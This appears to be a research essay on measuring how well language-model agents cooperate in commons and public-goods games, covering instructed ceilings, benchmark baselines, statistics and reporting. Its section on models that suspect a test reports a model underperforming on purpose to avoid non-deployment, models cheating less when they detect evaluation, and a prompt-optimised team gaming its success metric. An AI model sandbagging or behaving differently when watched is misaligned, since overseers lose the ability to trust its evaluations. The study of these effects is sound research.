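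A character trait, such as "you are cooperative", is vaguer because the agent has to decide what a cooperative character would do. It may rely on what the word usually suggests, such as politeness or generosity, instead of working through the payoffs.

A procedure tells agents which actions to take. Agents told to catch ten tons of fish a month would preserve the GovSim lake even if they could not calculate regrowth, because whoever wrote the instruction had already done the calculation. Stating the safe harvest also spares agents the calculation, even if it appears only as background information. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, tested a language model in a fishing game with a stated sustainable quota. The agents requested between 1.00 and 1.06 times the quota, and the stock never collapsed. This shows restraint, but not that the agents could have worked out the quota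 themselves. Explicit protocols for sharing information, and hints to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, also give agents some of the reasoning they would otherwise have to do. A procedure is still useful as an extra condition, because if agents succeed with it but fail with only the goal, they could carry out the plan but not find it.

The experimenter can also change the payoffs so that selfish agents want the best total. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a public goods game in which two players each receive 10 points a round. If a player contributes *c* and the two contribute *T* in total, the player earns

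10 − *c* + 0.8*T*,

so each contributed point costs its contributor 0.2 points. If both players instead received the average of their two payoffs, each would earn

10 + 0.3*T*,

and each contributed point would bring its contributor 0.3. But the new formula also makes it obvious that contributing is good for the group, which the agents would otherwise have had to work out.

Giving each player the sum instead of the average would create the same incentive but double the numbers, and the size of the numbers can affect cooperation. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied every payoff in a game by constants from 0.01 to 1,000, and the models' cooperation rates changed even though the incentives stayed the same. The effect also depended on the language of the prompt, although the Arabic and Chinese prompts worded the objective differently from the others.

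Finally, developers can train agents on a group reward, but this changes the model itself, including its skills and communication habits. During such training, the average score of Zarov and colleagues' agent teams on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. A comparison between the trained agents and their untrained predecessors would therefore reflect differences in both motive and competence. A stated goal is usually the best choice for an instructed ceiling because it changes the least besides motive.

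### Cooperative agents that earned the least

Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, show how a trait instruction can go wrong. In their game, Commons Harvest from Google DeepMind's Melting Pot collection, three agents move around a grid and collect apples worth one point each. Regrowth depends on the apples left nearby, and a tree that loses its last apple never recovers. Agents can also attack each other with a beam that removes the target from the game for five steps. GPT-4 chose the agents' actions, and GPT-3.5 handled most of the other work, such as planning.

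The experimenters ran ten simulations in each of five conditions. They gave the agents no personality in one condition, told them to be cooperative in another and told them to be selfish in a third. The other two added a short description of what being cooperative or selfish meant in the game. The agents with no personality earned the most per head, followed by the selfish agents and then the cooperative agents. If we treat the cooperative groups as the instructed run, W_C was below W_D and the motive shortfall was negative.

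Mosquera and colleagues attribute this mainly to attacks, which the cooperative agents rarely made, apparently because the models took cooperation to mean not attacking. Attacks could help even a group with no selfish members, because removing an agent for a few steps reduces competition when several are picking from one tree, which may leave more apples to regrow. The evidence for this explanation is counts of attacks, and running the game with the beam disabled would test it more directly.

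The instruction to cooperate also didn't make agents noticeably more careful with the trees. When the nearest apple was the last one on its tree, agents moved towards it about equally often in all five conditions, even though they knew that a patch could die if they ate everything on it. The measure is imperfect because it includes apples that the agent could not see. Mosquera and colleagues conclude that the agents had a limited understanding of the consequences of their actions.

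In another condition, the experimenters told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was selfish and a danger to the apples. The other two, which had no assigned personality, aimed 86% of their attacks at Pedro. The models could evidently use attacks to protect the apples once told which agent was the danger. An instruction to maximize the total number of apples collected might therefore have produced a higher W_C than "be cooperative" did. These models are old, and current ones would probably play much better, but a trait like "cooperative" is open to interpretation however capable the model is.

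### What each agent knows about the others

Even an agent that fully accepts a group goal may hold back if it doubts the others. In a stag hunt, players choose between a stag, which pays well only if enough of them hunt it, and a hare, which pays less but is certain. Zarov and colleagues ran a version with eight agents in which six had to choose stag and a hare paid 4 tokens. Suppose that each successful stag hunter receives 8 tokens and each unsuccessful one receives nothing. (These two payoffs are invented for illustration.)

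An agent that maximizes the group's total considers what its own choice adds. Choosing hare adds 4 tokens. If exactly five of the other seven choose stag, the agent's choice of stag makes the hunt succeed and produces 48 tokens. If six or seven others do, the hunt succeeds anyway and the agent adds only its own 8. Otherwise its choice adds nothing. Writing *P*₅ for the probability of exactly five and *P*₆₊ for six or more, it should choose stag when

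48*P*₅ + 8*P*₆₊ > 4.

If the agent thinks each of the others will independently choose stag with probability 50%, the left side is about 8.4 and the agent should choose stag. At 30%, the left side is only 1.2, so it should choose hare. The break-even probability is about 40%, compared with about 64% for a selfish agent, which counts only its own 8 tokens. So an agent with the group goal needs less confidence that the others will choose stag, but it still needs some.

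If the experimenter privately tells each agent to maximize the total, the hunt may fail because no agent knows that the others received the same instruction. The loss would then count as a competence shortfall even though the agents were willing and able. A sentence such as "Every agent has received this same instruction, including this sentence" would remove that doubt. The default run should include a matching sentence about the goal given in that run, or the two runs will differ in information as well as motive.

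This matters less in a standard public goods game, where a contribution raises the group's total whatever the others do. Even there, what agents believe about each other can change their behaviour. Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, in 20-round games. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. The table shows how much the false description changed the average contribution, out of 10 points a round, when both players had group-minded instructions and when both had selfish ones.

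| Model | Group-minded, first version | Group-minded, revised version | Selfish, first version | Selfish, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first version, models told to "prioritize collective welfare" gave less when they thought they were playing themselves, and models told to be selfish gave more. Long and Teplica suggest that the group-minded models may have become wary of defection, but in this game a partner's defection is no reason for an agent with a group goal to withhold points. The revised version said "prioritize mutual benefit" and mostly produced much smaller effects. It also stopped repeating the rules every round and stopped asking for reasons, so we can't attribute the change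 to the wording alone. When four actual copies of Sonnet 4 played together with the group-minded instruction, they contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more if they knew they were copies.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about shared instructions, because no agent learned what its partner had been told. It does show that a group-minded instruction alone doesn't determine behaviour. Repeating an instruction can also have side effects. In a few rounds, Sonnet 4 treated the repeated rules as a hint to reconsider its strategy, and in one game it complained of "the SEVENTH reminder".

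### A model trained on group reward

Zarov and colleagues trained their model, Avalon-M1-Mini, in teams of up to nine copies, each made up of a "CEO" and the specialists it hired. The copies shared a message board and learned from the same reward, which depended on the team's result. The researchers then tested successive versions of the model in games outside the training set. In the three-round stag hunt, the share of agents choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

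Zarov and colleagues argue that the agents became more cautious about one another, not more selfish. The share of agents whose reasoning mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% at training step 50 to 96–100% from step 150 onwards. Explicitly self-interested language fell from 30% of cases at step 50 to 18–25% towards the end. In two examples from step 180, agents noted that only four players had chosen stag in the first round and doubted that six would do so in the next.

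Doubt probably explains part of the decline, since it was reasonable to expect another failure after the first one. But an earlier failure can't explain why the first round failed. Mentions of safety don't distinguish the two accounts well, because they were already common when nearly every agent chose stag. The safe payoff also went to the agent itself. One agent reasoned that another hare would bring its total to 8 tokens, without calculating what its choice would do for the group. An agent can reason this way without using openly selfish language.

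The other games give mixed evidence. In a public goods game without punishment, average contributions fell from 81% of the endowment at training step 100 to 31% at step 150, then recovered to 50–53% by the end. From step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100. A final round has no future cooperation to protect, so fear of a failed joint effort is a poor explanation for agents contributing nothing. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

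In a game between two teams, agents increased the share of tokens they kept from 20% to 47–58%, which looks more selfish, but they also cut their spending on harming the other team from 56% to 10–12%. Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation had become more conditional on enforcement and immediate benefits. This explanation fits the results better than pure caution or pure selfishness.

They did not train a comparison model on individual rewards, so the decline may have come from additional training in general rather than from the group reward. Either way, an experimenter can't assume that agents trained on a shared reward will pursue joint welfare in a new game. An experimenter could test the caution account by telling the late versions to maximize the group's total, with and without telling them that every agent has the same goal. If they returned to choosing stag only when told that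 the goal was shared, doubt about the others would be the likely cause of the decline.

### Checking the instruction

The same instruction can produce very different behaviour depending on its format. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described a strategic, payoff-maximizing player in prose, in a bullet list and in a table. Two agents with the same description then played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per format. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms also increased cooperation, while changing the format of the game's history made little difference.

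Other experiments have found less sensitivity. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their public goods game as a community project and concluded that the models' core behaviour did not change. Llama's average contribution barely moved. But o1-mini's free-riding rate fell considerably, from 69.3% to 45.7%, though it remained much less cooperative than Llama. They ran the rewritten version only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

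An experimenter should therefore try several wordings and formats on each model. Willis and colleagues, for example, used four synonyms for each attitude. The default and instructed prompts should share a template and differ only in the sentence that states the goal. A control prompt with an extra sentence of similar length, unrelated to goals, also helps. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* found that some models are volatile under prompt changes in general.

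Different wordings of the instruction should at least mean the same thing to the agents. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar they were to their co-players. The models disagreed about what "similar" referred to in the first wording, so the experimenters revised it until one interpretation predominated.

Comprehension questions can catch such problems. An experimenter might ask what the agent's goal is, what the other agents' goals are, and which of two outcomes has the higher joint welfare. In Commons Harvest, a useful question would have been whether attacking another agent can ever help the group. Separate copies of the model should answer these questions, since being asked can lead an agent to consider something it otherwise would not have during the game. A correct answer shows only that the model can recognize the goal when asked about it.

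The experimenter also needs evidence that the instruction changed behaviour. One test is a choice so simple that skill hardly matters, such as giving up one point so that another agent gains three. An agent that accepts the group goal should do this every time. If it refuses, a low W_C in the main game is only weak evidence that the agent lacks competence.

Some models already cooperate so often that a cooperative instruction can hardly raise the rate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen cooperated fully in both conditions of the experiment, and Falcon and Gemma came close. If their rates didn't change, that would not show that the models had ignored the instruction. A selfish instruction can serve as an additional check. If cooperation falls, the model responds to assigned goals. If it doesn't, the high default rate may be hard to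 change with any instruction. Mosquera and colleagues' selfish agents, for instance, behaved much like those with no assigned personality.

W_C is meant to show what the agents can reach, so the best result over several prompts estimates it better than the average does. But the best result is partly due to luck, so it tends to be too high. Suppose that ten wordings work equally well in the fishery, that the total catch varies between runs with a standard deviation of 50 tons, and that the experimenter runs each wording five times. Each wording's average then has a standard error of about 22 tons, and the highest of the ten averages will exceed the true value by about 34 tons on average. To avoid this bias, the experimenter can choose the best wording from the first set of runs and then estimate W_C from new runs with that wording. None of the candidate prompts should contain a procedure,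 or the search will favour the prompt that reveals the most about the solution.

### Models that suspect a test

A model might also perform badly on purpose. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematical research but learned that developers would not deploy it if it answered more than 50% of questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This shows that a model can hide its ability when it has a reason to, but agents in a fishing game have no such reason, so the result is weak evidence that they would deliberately lower W_C.

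Further evidence suggests that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

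Not every study finds such an effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not their output mentioned being tested. However, a model's output is an unreliable guide to whether it has detected a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activations of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations to some extent. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, and the activation-based measure barely predicted which responses did.

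Anthropic's audit suggests that this recognition can affect decisions. As cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reviewers linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

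None of these experiments measured joint welfare. If suspicion makes agents more cooperative, it would mainly raise W_D, because the agents in the instructed run are already trying to cooperate. The motive shortfall would then be smaller in the experiment than in actual use. An experimenter can check for this by adding a line like peralice's to both the default and the instructed prompts and comparing the results with runs that omit it. But a game about tokens or an imaginary lake may look like a test even without that line, so finding no difference would not show that agents behave the same way outside experiments.

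## Choosing the reference point and reporting the result

Even if every agent accepts the instruction, the competence shortfall is only as accurate as W*, the best result that agents with only their own information can achieve. Experimenters who cannot calculate W* can instead use the result of an imaginary planner who knows everything and controls every move, the result of a scripted policy (a fixed program that plays by a known good rule), or the best observed run. These substitutes can differ widely even in a tiny game.

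### Guessing a partner's coin

Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin and see only their own result. Each must guess the other's coin without talking, and they win only if both guess correctly. A planner who sees both coins always wins. Agents who guess independently at random win a quarter of the time. If each agent guesses that the other's coin matches its own, they win whenever the coins match, which is half the time.

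No rule does better, because an agent's own coin gives it no information about the other one. Each agent is right half the time whatever rule it uses, so both can't be right more than half the time. A pair that wins 1/2 of its games therefore has no competence shortfall, although compared with the planner it would appear to lose half of what it could have won.

*Guess your neighbour's input* (Acín, Almeida and colleagues, 2012) analyses the same game for any number of players in a ring, each guessing the coin of the player on the right. With five players and fair coins, the best possible win rate is 1/16. *Hats* (van Uem, 2018) gives players more information, since each sees every hat except its own, whose colour it must guess. With two equally likely colours, the best win rate is 1/2 for any number of players, and they can reach it by all assuming that the number of black hats is even. A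 planner who saw everything would always win both games, so comparing players with the planner would make the five in the ring look far less competent than the five with hats, even if both groups played optimally.

W* also depends on which agents can send messages. If both agents can report their coins, W* rises to 1. If only one can, it stays at 1/2, because the agent that receives no message still has to guess.

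The calculation also assumes that the agents have settled on a rule. Guessing that the coins differ works as well as guessing that they match, but the pair never wins if one agent follows the first rule and the other follows the second. Van Uem's players can agree on a strategy beforehand, while AI agents in experiments often cannot. Being unable to agree matters most when the best plan requires identical agents to act differently, as in Willis and colleagues' collective-risk game, where exactly half the players should contribute.

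The table shows how the references compare when the coins are fair and when each lands heads 80% of the time.

| Reference | Win rate, fair coins | Win rate, 80% heads | As an estimate of W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner who sees both coins | 100% | 100% | Never too low, often too high |
| Best rule for agents who see only their own coin | 50% | 68% | Exact |
| Script that always guesses heads | 25% | 64% | Never too high, often too low |
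| Best run observed | Varies | Varies | Can be too high or too low |

The best observed run underestimates W* if no pair ever thinks of a good rule, but luck can also make it an overestimate. Suppose 20 pairs use the matching rule with fair coins for ten games each. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one pair wins eight or more games, and that result would suggest a W* of at least 80% instead of 50%.

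### Teams and the difficulty of finding W*

Economists call a group like the coin guessers a team. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, proposed studying teams first as a particularly simple form of organization, and Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory in a 1972 book, *Economic Theory of Teams*. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. In team theory, finding the best decision rules given who knows what gives W*.

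The instructed run is meant to turn the agents into a team by giving them a common interest. It doesn't guarantee common beliefs, so agents who are willing to cooperate can still fail at a stag hunt if they doubt that the others will.

Finding the best rules can be hard. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes an early result of Radner's for an easy case. If all the random quantities are normally distributed and the costs are quadratic, some linear rule is optimal. But Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard even when each member decides only once, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

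Decisions over several rounds are harder still. A single controller who sees everything can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that no polynomial-time method exists for two or more agents who each observe only part of the situation. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. The number of possible plans helps explain why. Two agents with two possible actions and two possible observations per round have 16,384 joint plans for three rounds, and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ for five.

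These are worst-case results, and many experimental games are much easier. In the fishery, every agent knows the stock, so the planner's 650 tons is also W* for agents who can agree on their catches. Agents who can freely share everything they know can do as well as a planner with all their information. In Deal or No Deal, honest players can tell each other their values, so W* is the division that planner would choose.

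### Putting bounds on W*

When W* can't be computed, an experimenter can still bound it from above and below. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) describes several easier problems whose solutions give upper bounds. One assumes a planner who sees the true state of the environment, and another assumes a planner who sees all the agents' observations but not the state. A third keeps the agents separate but lets them learn one another's observations one round late. In a coin game played once, both planners always win, but the delayed observations arrive too late to help, so the third method gives a bound of exactly 1/2.

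Any policy that someone has found gives a lower bound, apart from sampling error. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) notes that good upper bounds are harder to obtain, even for a single agent, because they require reasoning about all possible policies.

Together, the bounds give a range for the competence shortfall. Suppose a pair wins 60% of games with the 80% coins. The script that always guesses heads wins 64%, so the shortfall is at least 4 percentage points. The planner gives an upper bound of 40 points, and the true shortfall is 8. A range this wide is weak evidence about the agents' skill, but reporting it is less misleading than reporting 40 alone.

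A script is most useful when it does much better than the agents, because it then shows that the task allowed better results than they achieved. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compared language models with two standard search algorithms on tasks of varying complexity. The algorithms reached final payoffs of 97–100, while the default language-model agents reached 84–91. By round 5, the algorithms were finding near-best solutions at a rate that the better of two language-model versions had not matched by round 15.

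Such a comparison is fair only if the script uses no information that the agents lack. A fishing script that is given the final month doesn't provide a lower bound on what agents without that information could reach. In environments simple enough for a script to play perfectly, such as the one in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, the script's result is W*.

### Welfare efficiency and its floor

Raw totals are hard to compare across games, so researchers often rescale them. If W_min is the worst possible joint welfare, the welfare efficiency of an outcome *W* is

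(*W* − W_min) / (W* − W_min).

Some researchers use a different floor in place of W_min, which can change the figure dramatically. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, where each agent gets 52 tokens a round if all contribute fully and 40 if nobody does, the worst outcome is −40, if balances can go below zero: each agent keeps its 20 tokens, spends its 20-token allowance on punishing others, and loses 60 tokens to their punishments. Two of the models in that experiment would receive these scores:

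| Floor, in tokens per agent | GPT-4o (48.07 tokens) | o3-mini, high effort (36.95 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst possible outcome, −40 | 96% | 84% |
| Zero | 92% | 71% |
| Nobody contributes or punishes, 40 | 67% | −25% |

The same behaviour produces a gap between the models of 12 percentage points with one floor and 93 with another. The worst-case floor keeps every score between 0 and 1, but it can make a serious failure look minor when agents would hardly ever produce the worst outcome. It helps to state separately what a group earns if nobody cooperates.

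Zero is a poor floor unless it is the worst outcome. *ToMPO* (2025) divides the actual total by the best possible total and replaces negative scores with zero, so every group with a negative total gets the same score. Adding a fixed payment to both totals also raises such a ratio, even if behaviour stays the same. Agents who contribute nothing earn 20 of a possible 32 tokens (63%) if we exclude the 20-token allowance, and 40 of 52 (77%) if we include it.

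One useful ratio avoids the problem, because the floor cancels out. The share of the loss that disappears under the cooperative instruction is

(W_C − W_D) / (W* − W_D),

which is 260/390, or 67%, in the invented fishery whatever floor we choose.

### What each measure hides

Total payoff ignores how the agents share it. A fishery where one agent lands all 650 tons scores the same as one where five agents split them equally. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked how much this matters in 1,535 two-player scenarios about AI risks. It scored outcomes by the sum of the payoffs, by the lower payoff, and by the product of each player's gain over its lowest possible payoff. All three measures identified the same best outcomes in 90% of scenarios.

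The exceptions were all games of Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way. Suppose both players get 3 points if both give way, but if only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. The sum is 6 in both cases, but the lower payoff is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Cobben and colleagues used only symmetric games with two options per player, so agreement may well be lower in bargaining.

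A group can keep its resource alive and still waste much of its potential catch. If five agents catch one ton each a month, the lake survives the year but they land only 60 tons. The best plan empties the lake in the last month, which a simple survival measure might count as a collapse. Agreement rates have a similar weakness because they count poor deals as successes. The trained selfish pairs in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* nearly always agreed but reached the Pareto frontier less than half the time. Equality is also insufficient as the only measure, since a group in which everyone gets nothing has a perfect score.

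A group can also succeed without the cooperation that the game was supposed to require. In the game in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), each agent must avoid a hidden unsafe option. Only another agent can identify that option, by paying a fee, and then post a warning. Malenfant had the model Muse Spark 1.1 revise its own prompt to raise the score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which agents paid to check fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

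The unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so the agents had learned a shortcut. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5% under one arrangement and to zero under another. The shortcut was not apparent from the success rate, but recording whether agents obtained, shared and used the information revealed it.

### Counting runs and pairing them

Five agents who fish for twelve months produce 60 catches but only one independent run, because each catch affects the later ones. Treating the catches as 60 independent observations makes the result look far too precise. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, reports that accounting for this kind of grouping can make standard errors more than three times as large. It also warns that a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two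 models. In Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, for example, GPT-5.2's scores across five repeated runs had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

Pairing the runs can remove some of this noise. Suppose that regrowth in the invented fishery now depends on random weather, and that the best policy catches 650 tons on average. The experimenter generates five weather sequences from five random seeds and uses each sequence once with the default prompt and once with the instructed one. The catches, in tons, are:

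| Seed | Default run | Instructed run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 470 | 290 |
| 2 | 330 | 560 | 230 |
| 3 | 220 | 450 | 230 |
| 4 | 310 | 590 | 280 |
| 5 | 260 | 530 | 270 |
| Average | 260 | 520 | 260 |

If we ignore the pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the motive shortfall runs from about 172 to 348 tons. But good weather raises both catches, so the differences vary much less than the catches themselves. An interval based on the differences runs from about 225 to 295 tons. For the same reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors when comparing models.

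Sharing a seed fixes the weather but not the randomness in the models' replies. Lowering the models' sampling temperature would reduce that randomness, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against doing so just to reduce variance. It is better to do more runs.

The share of the loss due to motive needs its own interval, because the default catch appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Fieller's method, a standard technique for ratios, gives about 55% to 82% around the estimate of 67%. The ratio becomes useless when there is little loss to divide. If the default runs had averaged 640 tons, only ten tons would remain to explain. An uncertainty of 35 tons in the difference would then be too large to estimate the share due to motive, though the difference in tons would still be informative.

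A null test can check the whole procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. An experimenter measuring a motive shortfall can likewise compare two separate sets of runs that both use the default prompt. If the analysis often finds a clear difference between them, its intervals are too narrow.

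### Checking that the dilemma exists

None of these statistics help if the environment doesn't work as its description suggests. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) adapted GovSim so that four agents drew materials from a shared stock over eight periods. Each agent could request up to 36 units a period. In one condition, each agent also started with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 units a period, and left the game if its reserve ran out. To survive all eight periods, an agent therefore had to request an average of at least 13.75 units a period.

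As Downes and colleagues report, this environment contained no commons dilemma. Agents received whatever they requested, even if the stock was too small to cover it, so no agent's requests affected what another received. An empty stock always recovered to 30 units, so it could never collapse, and taking less only made an agent poorer.

The agents held back anyway. All 135 groups in the experiment survived, but between 22% and 32% of the agents with reserves went bankrupt, depending on the model, so the survival rate alone makes cooperation look more successful than it was. Claude Sonnet 4.6's groups finished with almost exactly 30 units in stock every time, but the restocking rule produced that number, so it is not evidence of precise coordination. Scripts that always requested 20 units, always requested 36 or chose at random also ended at 30.

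Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents followed the cooperative story in the prompt instead of the actual payoffs, though they acknowledge other possible explanations. The scenario described a shared stock that needed time to regenerate, so some restraint was reasonable at first. An instructed run in this environment could have been badly misleading, because agents told to maximize joint welfare might have taken even less. An experimenter who assumed that restraint was optimal would then have judged the agents competent when they were making a mistake.

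An experimenter could find the problem by running scripts before any language model. In a real commons, a group of greedy scripts should earn less in total than a group of restrained ones. In GovSim, five scripts that each request 20 tons empty the lake in the first month and land 100 tons, while five that each request ten land 600 over the year. But in Downes and colleagues' environment, four scripts that each request 36 units collect 1,152 over the eight periods, while four that each request 7.5 collect only 240. The experimenter should also replace one restrained script with a greedy one. In a social dilemma, the greedy script gains and the others lose, but in this environment the others' totals would not change.

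For games with a payoff table, checking the payoffs directly is enough. Cobben and colleagues tested whether each scenario's payoffs were ordered as its game requires, and 1,530 of the 1,535 were. They also included 28 scenarios with no conflict of interest. The models chose the best joint action in nearly all of these, so their failures elsewhere probably did not come from an inability to read the scenarios.

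### What to report

A report of an instructed ceiling should state:

- the exact default and instructed prompts, what each agent could observe, and whether the agents could talk or agree on a plan beforehand
- W_D, W_C and W* in the game's own units, and the floor behind any efficiency score
- how the experimenters obtained W*, and whether it is exact, an upper bound or a lower bound
- the number of independent runs under each prompt, which runs shared a seed, and an interval for W_C − W_D
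- how payoffs varied between agents, and how often agents went bankrupt, failed to agree or made invalid moves
- the results of greedy, restrained and mixed groups of scripts in the same environment

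## Results in commons and public-goods games

GovSim made commons games a standard test of cooperation between language models, but its original experiments consist of default runs. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues used the same arithmetic in three stories, about a lake of fish, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. One model played all five agents in a run, and each model played each story five times. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource alive for all twelve months in 8 of its 15 runs (53%). Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6, while smaller models such as Llama-3-8B exhausted every resource in the first month. These survival rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments show that a collapse is hard to explain without an instructed run.

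The prompt gave each fisherman the goal of optimizing his own income over many months. Under goals like this, GPT-4o's groups harvested an average of 330 units, or 55% of the 600 that five agents get by taking ten each a month. Emptying the lake is a poor way to pursue that goal, because future income depends on the fish surviving. The 270-unit shortfall may therefore reflect miscalculation or mistrust as much as greed.

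In a further experiment, Piatti and colleagues started with four GPT-4o agents and after three months added a newcomer, which they told to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The average harvest per agent fell from 66 units to 34.8, and the survival rate from 53% to 33%. The newcomer's instructions probably explain much of this drop, but it also knew nothing about the earlier months, so it may have overfished partly because it had never learned the group's limit.

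### Separate tests of skill

Piatti and colleagues gave each model four tests of 150 problems to find out which abilities mattered, then compared the scores with how long the model's groups survived. For each test, the table shows R², the share of the variation in survival time between models that the scores account for.

| Test | R² |
|---|---|
| Work out how the resource changes | 0.69 |
| Choose a sustainable harvest with no group to deal with | 0.92 |
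| Calculate the sustainable limit, assuming equal harvests | 0.76 |
| Calculate the limit after forming a belief about the others' harvests | 0.82 |

Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group. The correlations fit that conclusion, but they are calculated across models, and larger models are usually better at arithmetic, negotiation and following instructions, so any of these could be responsible. The test with the highest R² is also the one that least isolates skill, because a model that chooses its own harvest can calculate the sustainable amount and still take more.

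Preventing agents from talking also increased their overuse of the resource by 22% in the four models that survived most often. When they could talk, agents spent much of the conversation negotiating limits, which helps both agents who have miscalculated and agents who don't trust one another.

### A hint that contains the answer

Piatti and colleagues also tried a hint based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. In a sentence added to each agent's memory, they told it that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the following month. The simulation filled in the amount, which is ten tons each when the lake is full. On average, the hint added four months of survival and 29 units of harvest per agent.

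The hint gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many of the models could not reliably calculate, so this result is not clear evidence that moral reasoning made them more cooperative. The hinted runs differ from the default ones in information and possibly in motive. The agents' goal was still to maximize their own income, so these are not instructed runs and their results are not an instructed ceiling.

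*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per condition, confirmed the original pattern and added newer models. Efficiency here is the catch as a percentage of 600 tons.

| Model | Months survived, default | Months survived, hint | Efficiency, default | Efficiency, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 100% | 100% |
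| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 16.7% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 24.4% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 19.4% | 61.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 27.3% | 16.7% |

The most informative case is GPT-4o, whose agents never overfished in the default runs but caught so little that they lost about 40% of the possible income. The hint raised their catch from 71 to 116 tons each. More concern for the group can't easily explain this increase, because agents who wanted only their own income already had reason to catch more, but they needed to know how much was safe.

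GPT-4o-mini is harder to interpret. In a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, a GPT-4o-mini agent explained its catch of 20 tons by saying, "I thought it might help me get ahead". It added that it now realized the lake would not recover fast enough if everyone did that. The first remark suggests a competitive motive and the second a mistake about regrowth, but either could be an excuse made up afterwards. Groups with one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents lasted all twelve months, while groups with three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents lasted only one. The agents fish before they first talk, so the DeepSeek-V3 agents could not restrain the others before the first harvest.

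Curvo and colleagues also turned the fishery into a shared house where agents must remove rubbish, which they describe as mathematically equivalent. Most models that had collapsed in the fishery now lasted the full year, including GPT-4o-mini and both Llama-3 models. Agents sometimes proposed a rota, which they never did when fishing. A fixed inability to handle the arithmetic therefore does not explain the models' failure in the fishery. The familiar household setting may have made them more willing to share the work or suggested a ready-made solution.

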